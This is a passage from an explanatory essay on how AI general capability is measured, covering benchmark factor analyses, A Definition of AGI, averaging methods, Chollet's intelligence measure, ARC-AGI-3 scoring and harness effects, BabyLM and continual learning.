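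Krakauer looked at whether the factor has changed over time. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. Krakauer's method also gives higher percentages than factor analysis does. When *k* tests all have the same correlation *r*, the share is

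share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For four human tests that correlate at 0.5, this comes to 62.5%. If the last of Krakauer's figures still holds when more models are tested, recent models differ from one another in about as many ways as people do, and a model's good score on one test is only moderate evidence of how it will do on another.

### What is left after the general factor

Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers, measure something the academic ones miss. The four did not form a separate factor. Zhu then left out one of them at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77.1% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 80.8%. This small gain was fairly consistent with the statistical methods that fitted best, but with another family of methods the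 plain average predicted better. For someone choosing between models, one overall score therefore predicts most of the differences in performance on these work-like tasks.

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. Ilić and Gignac found one main factor, while other teams have reported three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. Zhu attributes such disagreements partly to each team's rule for when to stop adding factors. The *ADELE technical blog* points to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and machines may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults.

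Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what the index leaves out. One dimension captured about half the variance in the data. A second, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished models good at operating computers and doing office tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. The post's author thinks Anthropic probably made Claude that way on purpose, by concentrating on software work.

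That matters because the general factor has two possible explanations. In what the post calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers can afford to supply them. Similarly, expensive houses tend to have both a large kitchen and a large garden, although building the kitchen doesn't improve the garden.

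Benchmark scores would look much the same under the deep explanation and the contingent one. The two differ on tasks that no developer has worked on, where only the deep explanation gives a reason to expect success. The Claude dimension is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, as the post acknowledges. Heavy spending on training data for particular industries is somewhat better evidence, though developers might spend the money even if skills transferred well between tasks. The post suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether models rank the same on it as they do elsewhere. The BabyVision puzzles come close to such a test. Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on them compared with a small Qwen model that it beat on academic knowledge, which is hard to explain if one ability governs both.

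### Ranking models does not show that any of them is even

Even a perfect general factor would not show whether a model has a person's range of abilities. Suppose three models and a group of adults take three tests.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| Middle model | 75 | 70 | 4 |
| Newest model | 90 | 90 | 6 |
| Average adult | 80 | 80 | 98 |

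Across the models, every correlation between tests is exactly 1, and a single factor accounts for all the differences. Yet the newest model beats the average adult on two tests and can hardly do the third. The correlations don't reflect this gap because calculating them subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread. A 6 in clock reading then becomes equivalent to a 90 in arithmetic, since each is the highest of the three models' scores by the same relative margin.

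This is less of a problem with people, because psychologists know how people score in absolute terms. For example, almost any adult who can do a bookkeeper's arithmetic can also read a clock. We can't learn whether the same is true of a machine from correlations between models.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had the same problem when it added people to Epoch's index. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, but about as well as guessing on the science questions of GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank both the people and the models correctly. The lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimated four abilities for each test-taker, and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

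At the end of August 2026, the leading models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge. On the hardest set of GPQA questions, for example, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the field scored 81.2%. On abstract puzzles, the models probably did better than the average person but worse than experts. On long tasks that involve using tools, they were roughly level with a skilled generalist. The lab cautions that the lead in science reflects how much the models can recall more than their ability to do research.

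These placings are based on little data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. The calculation became stable only after the lab added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out a few days later, so the order may already have changed.

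Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for models that could solve complex mathematics problems but struggled with very easy ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index cites reading analogue clocks as a more recent example. Any such example may be out of date within months, because developers can train models to fix a weakness once it is well known. Fixing clock reading, however, doesn't show whether a model has other weaknesses that nobody has publicised. To find those, a tester needs a list of abilities that someone drew up without knowing where models fail.

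### Scoring a model on ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in psychology, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy based on a century of factor analysis. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom.

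The procedure divides 100 points equally among ten broad areas, then splits each area's ten points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, deduction is worth two points, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) four, understanding what other people think two, and planning and adapting to feedback one each. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten in this area, losing two points on induction and one on adapting to feedback. The table lists all ten areas, with example tasks for each.

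| Area | A task of this kind | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the spelling mistakes in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
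| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score rose from about a quarter of the maximum to over half in about two years, but the gain was very uneven across areas. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but, like GPT-4, scored zero for storing new memories. Within memory retrieval, it got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

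Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can score a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from contamination, since there is no answer key to leak, but two careful scorers could give the same model different totals. Their project website lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, the newer of the two, dates from August 2025, so these scores don't describe the state of AI today.

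A deeper limitation is that the list comes from studies of how people differ. Such studies cannot detect an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, because it causes no differences in scores. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critical essay, objects that GPT-5 lacks something that even a twelve-year-old has and that nobody has defined. This objection is too vague to test, but if everyone shares the missing quality, that would explain why researchers have not named it in a century of intelligence testing.

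### How averaging hides gaps

An equally weighted sum of ten areas is their arithmetic mean, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Here are three profiles, each with five abilities scored out of 100. A profile's geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of its five scores.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
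| 95, 95, 95, 10, 5 | 60 | 34 | 5 |
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

All three are equally capable by the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean falls as the profile becomes less even, and it is zero if any score is zero because the scores are multiplied together.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, and so prefers stricter averages. These belong to one family, with an exponent *p* that sets how strict they are:

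*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely still. Fourati did not pick one value of *p* but averaged the results from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with arithmetic means of 27 and 58. (The 58 comes from slightly different area scores.)

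Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of pattern puzzles, and takes this as a sign that 24 is more realistic than 58. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a score on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean of 58 just as well.

The strict averages are also unstable when a score is near zero. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, although the true figure is 0, because he replaced the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. If he had used 1 point out of 100 instead, the scores in the table above would give about 39. If a developer raised memory storage from 0 to 30 and changed nothing else, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. A reader who saw only the geometric means would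 think the system had improved broadly.

The appropriate average depends on how the work combines the abilities. A translation agency that uses a model for French and German but sends Japanese to a person is unaffected by the model's poor Japanese, so an arithmetic mean over French and German is reasonable. A receptionist has to hear the caller, understand the request and remember it until the right person comes back, so the weakest ability limits the result even when the mean is high.

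Strict averages can be misleading for people, too. A blind lawyer would score zero for visual processing, so her geometric mean would be zero even though she clearly has general intelligence. The ten individual scores are more informative than any average of them.

### Predicting success from what an item demands

An average score can also hide which tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems with the same average may fail on completely different tasks, one on only the easiest and the other on only the hardest. They would call a system general if it succeeds reliably on tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. Most users assume without noticing that a system that answers a hard question well can also answer easier ones, so they stop checking those.

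Ability-demand profiles, which Zhou and colleagues propose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, apply the idea of difficulty to several abilities at once. Instead of asking how models differ from one another, they ask what each test item requires. The method has three steps:

1. Rate how much each item demands of each ability, using written descriptions of the levels.
2. For each ability, find the level of demand at which the model's success falls to about half.
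3. Rate a new item in the same way, and predict success or failure by comparing its demands with the model's levels.

Suppose the levels go from 0 to 5, and a model can handle demands up to level 5 in reading, 5 in arithmetic and 2 in keeping track of several things at once. A question about changing trains twice on a Sunday might require level 2 in reading, 1 in arithmetic and 4 in keeping track. The model's average level is 4, well above the question's average, but its profile predicts failure because the question requires level 4 in keeping track and the model only reaches 2.

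A profile has an advantage over a general factor because it describes one model by reference to the items and doesn't depend on the other models in the sample. Adding fifty weak models to the sample changes the correlations and therefore the general factor. Anyone can also test a profile by using it to predict the model's results on items it has not yet taken. A fair test compares these predictions with a simple guess. If a model gets 80% of items right, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time, so a useful profile has to do better than that.

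The ratings are the weak point, because people wrote the level descriptions with human abilities in mind, and an item can be hard for a machine for reasons that no human scale measures. Reading a clock, for example, would get a low rating on almost any scale of human difficulty. If a model with high levels on every scale still fails at it, the scales are missing an ability that matters for that model, and the prediction will be wrong on every item that needs that ability.

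### The claim that general intelligence is already here

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current AI already has general intelligence. Their case deserves to be taken seriously, because we don't require people to be good at everything before we call them generally intelligent. Most people could not pass a bar examination, write working software and discuss medicine in several languages. We would call someone who could do all of this generally intelligent even if they were bad at mazes. Critics who require a machine to be equally good at every task may be setting a standard that no human could meet.

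In one technical sense, AI models plainly do have general intelligence. Psychologists observe the general factor at every level of ability, and in this sense "general intelligence" means that abilities correlate, not that they are high. Krakauer concludes that AI models have general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". But this describes how abilities vary across a population of models, and it would be equally true if none of them could read a clock.

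In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd answers the broader claim with a practical standard for AGI, which is that employers would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. He thinks AI clearly has not met it. Some people reply that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right software around them. Todd doubts this because some of the gaps seem to be in basic skills. He adds that if the necessary software does not exist yet, neither does AGI.

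Todd's standard is stricter than the one in *A Definition of AGI*, which covers only mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say their standard does not directly predict what AI will automate. A machine could score 100 on their scale and still be a poor plumber, or score lower because it can't judge rhythm and still be an excellent accountant. People using different standards may therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree about everything a particular system can do.

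The argument intensified in September 2026 when, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra without defining the term. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, also criticises Marcus. He is one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, but here he used a different list of ten requirements, drawn from a bet, and several of them look more like superhuman ability. Both complaints are fair, because a claim without a definition cannot be checked, and a critic who changes definitions after a new model appears can be accused of moving the bar. Marcus could have replied better by scoring Astra on the ten areas in *A Definition of AGI*.

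The comparison with human unevenness is still Chen and his colleagues' best argument, and its strength depends on how people deal with gaps in their abilities. The blind lawyer learned to read by touch, knows which documents she needs someone to describe to her, and remembers next week what she found out today. Her other abilities make up for the missing one because she can keep learning. GPT-5 scored zero on storing what it had just learned, an ability it would have needed to make up for its own gaps in this way.

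## Judging how a system learns something new

A test score shows what someone can do but not how much teaching it took. Two pupils may both get 80% in French, one after a term of lessons and the other after six years in Lyon. A school choosing one of them to take up Finnish would want to know which was which. Most AI benchmarks don't measure how much training a system needed to reach its score, so a high score is weak evidence of how the system will handle a new kind of task.

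### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this difference. He argued that developers can give a program skill at any task they know about in advance, either by writing in the necessary knowledge, as Deep Blue's makers did, or by supplying enough training examples. He imagines a program that only stores situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for the next one.

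Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, but a chess program's makers may have done that learning for it. Chollet concluded that skill at a single task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many new tasks. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks it did not know beforehand.

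*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but treats it as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet also did not claim that his definition was the only valid one. An employer whose work keeps changing has reason to care about this efficiency whether or not it is called intelligence.

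### The parts of Chollet's measure

The measure has four parts besides skill itself:

- Scope is the set of tasks on which someone compares the learners, with a weight for how much each task matters.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the simplest behaviour that works in practice sessions falls short of what the test requires.
- Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the learner already had before practice began.
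- Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives during practice. Repetition adds to the total only if the learner had failed to absorb the lesson the first time.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are "true". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. If the simplest rule had also passed the test, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero.

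In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the learner's intelligence is the weighted average over the scope. Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.5. One started with prior knowledge of 0.2 and needed 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8. The other started with 0.1 but needed the same lessons several times over, for a total experience of 0.9, and scores 0.4. An ordinary benchmark would have reported a tie.

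Nobody has computed this measure for a real system. Chollet defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience in terms of the length of the shortest computer program that would solve the task, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find shortest programs. For a task such as recognising a dog, nobody knows even roughly what the shortest program looks like. The tester would also need to know how much of that program a model already contained, and would have to average over every task in the scope and every course of practice that could lead to success. Chollet left the search for a "computable approximation" to later work.

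### From pattern puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's practical substitute was a test designed to hold prior knowledge roughly equal and make every task new. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The puzzles require only what he calls core knowledge, such as object persistence and basic geometry. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

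The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on that test and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, suspects that some of this skill also came from training on similar puzzles, perhaps without the developers intending it. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. A computer can generate and check millions of similar puzzles, and a model that has trained on enough of them has little left to work out. Gemini's use of the colour code is good evidence that its training data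 included ARC material, but it does not show how much that training raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and may press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. In one game, tu93, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, but has to discover this by moving and watching what happens. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

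The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. Ten people tried each game, and the designers included it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people solved each one, and a typical person might well get stuck.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

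The score rewards a player for needing few actions, which stand in for experience in Chollet's formula. The calculation has six steps:

1. Count the actions the AI takes on each level it completes. Thinking between actions is free.
2. Divide the human baseline by that count. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level.
3. Cap the result at 1.15, so that one lucky discovery cannot dominate, and square it.
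4. Average the levels of a game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on.
5. Limit the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed.
6. Average the scores of all the games.

Here is a made-up game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
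| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.42, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 29%. The AI completed four of the five levels, so its score is much lower than the share of the game it solved. An AI that completed every level of every game but took twice as many actions as a human would score only 25%.

People would not score 100% on this scale either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so it is more demanding than an average player's performance.

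*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a version of the formula to 106 maze problems, but uses 70% of each problem's step limit in place of a human baseline. It warns that this reference point is not a calibrated human standard, so a score of 100 would not mean that a program had matched people.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

These are the best scores on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, with GPT-5.6 Sol included for comparison.

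| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a revised report. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, under slightly different scoring rules.

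News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The technology site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch story made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for about two months.

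The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The standard one keeps the notes the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the older part of a long conversation into a summary. Neither contains advice about the games.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that in the official harness, Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure a model in isolation from its settings.

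Chollet accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them. The foundation had good reason to be strict about custom harnesses. A Duke University team's harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the people who built the harness had presumably supplied most of the understanding.

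### Whether the model or the whole system learned

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the September scores to measure two things. Scores with the standard harness show how models compare when each has to decide for itself what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. Scores with the Provider Adapter show how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

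TNW stresses how much the harness mattered. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. But the harness contained no information about the maze, so the model must have inferred the rules, including that the guards move. The harness kept those inferences available. A child who forgot her plan after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't count her ordinary memory as outside help.

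In a stricter sense, the model learned nothing in either condition, because its parameters did not change during the game. Its discoveries were kept only in the text and stored reasoning that the harness passed back to it. A buyer can reasonably go by the 99.9% if they get the model with that harness, but should expect less if they plan to run it in a simpler system. Any claim that a machine learned as a person does has to be about the model and harness together, and they kept what was learned only until the game ended.

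At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the foundation's Greg Kamradt called the result effectively human parity on the benchmark. The foundation still declined to call Astra a general intelligence because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

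An action count also omits much of Chollet's formula. It measures the model's experience during the game but not its prior knowledge. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model's score would rise because it would have less to discover.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, shows signs of this. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it could not have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Running Astra on Witness would be a good check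 on its score, too.

The only later score is lower and comes from a different contest. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, where a program has nine hours and no network connection. Entrants cannot use a commercial model such as Astra, so the score reflects what they can run on the competition's machines.

### How much language a child hears

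Children learn to talk from far less language than a model trains on. The *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Developers train large models on trillions of words. A child who heard 5 million words a year would need 200,000 years to hear one trillion.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, tests how much of this text is necessary. In its two main tracks, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech and children's books. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first contest did better on its tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on vastly more text. This result undermines the claim that a neural network needs trillions of words to learn English grammar. Because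 the tests concentrated on grammar and language understanding, it does not show that 100 million words are enough to produce a useful assistant.

The winning BabyLM models learned differently from children. Training repeatedly on the same text helped, but presenting easier material first, as a parent or teacher would, helped little. Wilcox (2025), reviewing the first contest, concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for a human mind. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores closely tracked the amount of computation used, and that no entry in the track combining text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. The 2026 contest adds Dutch and Chinese, which will show whether the successful methods suit only English (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM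 Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

Written sentences are much tidier than what an infant gets. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on 863 hours of video from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 30 months. A parent in these videos may ask about a sock while the camera points at the ceiling. To measure this mismatch, the researchers had another model rate how well each remark fitted the picture from the same moment and how well it fitted a random one. A score of 0 means the true and random pairs got the same ratings, and 1 means the two sets of ratings did not overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the infants' videos 0.012.

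The models were then tested on about 3,700 items covering nouns, adjectives and sentence structure. The items used only words from each model's training material. Models trained on the infants' videos scored close to chance. Models of the same two designs trained on a similar quantity of captioned photographs scored close to CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from across the web. The quantity of data therefore does not explain why the video-trained models did worse. Lin and colleagues have made the problem a public challenge in which entrants may use only the infants' videos.

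The comparison with real infants is less exact. At twelve waking hours a day, 863 hours is about ten weeks of one child's life, and a two-year-old has been awake for several thousand hours. The models also could not turn the camera, pick up the sock or see whether the parent was pointing at it. Their failure shows these training methods cannot use what the camera recorded, which is only part of the information the child had.

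### Choosing what to find out

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives particular weight to children's own exploration, which no camera can supply. She sees childhood as a protected period when children can try things out because adults take care of their needs. Much of her evidence comes from the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right blocks, called blickets, on top.

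In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds and university students first saw examples of how a detector worked. For some of them, it lit up only when two blickets were on it together. They then saw that a new block, D, did nothing alone but lit up the detector when placed on it with another new block, F. If one blicket is enough to light the detector, only F is a blicket, but if it takes two, both blocks are. Among participants who had seen the two-blicket examples, the children were more likely than the adults to apply that rule and pick both blocks. The adults tended to keep to the more usual idea that one cause is enough.

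Gopnik, Eliza Kosoy and colleagues later put the detector on a screen, so that children and learning programs could choose which blocks to try. The children's choices differed clearly from those of a program designed to make the most informative test each time. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the task. The models readily found rules in which one blicket was enough but had trouble when two were needed, and their pattern of answers resembled the adults' more than the children's.

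In Chollet's terms, the adults and the models had a strong prior. This prior usually speeds up learning, because most light switches do work on their own, but it slows learning when the world is different. Testers should not assume that current models still have the same difficulty, because those models are older than Astra, which had to discover stranger rules in ARC-AGI-3. The fairest way to find out would be to let current models choose their own blocks and count how many trials they and the children need.

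### The head start from evolution

One reply to all these comparisons is that evolution has shaped a child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a model starts with random parameters, so its training has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and childhood. Chollet accepts the premise, saying that people are born with assumptions about objects, space and other agents, and that their ability to learn quickly comes from these. ARC-AGI-3 favours people in this respect, because its designers built the games around such assumptions.

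The reply weakens the claim that children are better learners in Chollet's sense, because his formula counts prior knowledge against a learner whatever its source. But evolution cannot have supplied the content of what children learn. Children don't inherit the English word for "sock", and a baby adopted from Korea into a French family grows up speaking French. The human genome also holds only about 750 megabytes, roughly the size of 100 million words of text, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Evolution must therefore provide mainly a way of learning.

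For someone deciding how to use a system, the size of the advantage matters more than its origin. A new employee who learns the filing system in a morning is useful that afternoon, whether she learned it quickly because of inherited ability or schooling.

### Why a deployed model forgets

She will also still know the filing system next month. A model's lasting knowledge is in its parameters, or weights, which developers normally leave fixed after training. A user who explains her firm's invoicing rules to a chatbot adds text to the conversation but does not change the weights. The model can use the rules while they are in its context, the material it can take into account at one time. It can't use them in a new conversation unless the software has saved them and adds them to the new context.

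Context is limited, and detailed material fills it quickly. One frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells. The official harness that OpenAI examined had room for 175,000 characters, so it could hold at most 42 frames, and a long game can easily take more moves than that.

Notes are the usual substitute. In the standard harness, Astra developed a shorthand for its own use. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Such notes work well if the writer knows what will matter later. If Astra left a detail out of its notes on level 2 and needed it on level 5, it could not look it up.

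Developers could instead retrain the model on what its users have told it. But the same weights support old and new skills, so changing them to teach a new skill can damage old ones. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they taught it to add two, it soon lost most of its ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces it, but developers have to keep the old examples and pay to train on them again. After each change, they would also need to check that the model was still safe and still good at everything else.

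### Whether notes and long context are enough

Continual learning means adding lasting knowledge and skills without losing the old ones. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI's inability to do this is a serious obstacle to it doing most people's jobs. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Much of what makes an employee valuable after six months also has to be learned through practice, such as a sense of which customers mean what they say.

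The opposing view is that a model with enough context, good notes and broad training can learn what it needs while it works. The strongest evidence for this view from 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, where Astra worked out unfamiliar rules in fewer actions than people usually needed, without any change to its weights. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it keep notes of its own choosing, and nearly 100% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. This suggests that brief notes were a poor substitute for a fuller record, even within one game.

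The designers built each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and most take only a few. Nothing learned in one game carries over to the next. A game's rules are also exact enough to write down, unlike a saxophonist's control of her breath. Chollet's formula has a similar limit because he assumes, for simplicity, that the learner returns to its starting state before each task. These results therefore give little evidence of how a system would do in a job where March's work depends on what someone learned in January.

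A human case suggests that both sides are partly right. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He still had an above-average IQ and could hold an intelligent conversation, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. He didn't need continual learning to have general intelligence as IQ tests measure it, but he did need it to manage his own affairs. GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*, was in a somewhat similar position, though a model can read its old notes much faster than Molaison could.

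An employer could test this by giving a system a similar job each week for three months and counting the corrections it needs. One copy would start afresh each week, another would keep notes, and a third would have its weights retrained on the earlier jobs. A human trainee would do the same work. If the copy with notes went from 20 corrections to 3, as the trainee did, notes would be enough for that job. If it levelled off at 12, the trainee would have learned something the notes had not captured. The employer should also repeat some tasks from before the trial, in case retraining has made the third copy worse at them.

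## Judging whether performance lasts over long tasks

A system that does every part of a job well can still fail at the whole job because it has many parts, even if the job requires no new learning. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one wrong step ruins the whole. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of finishing. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. The second agent finishes more than twice as often, but a test of single steps would show a difference of less than one percentage point.

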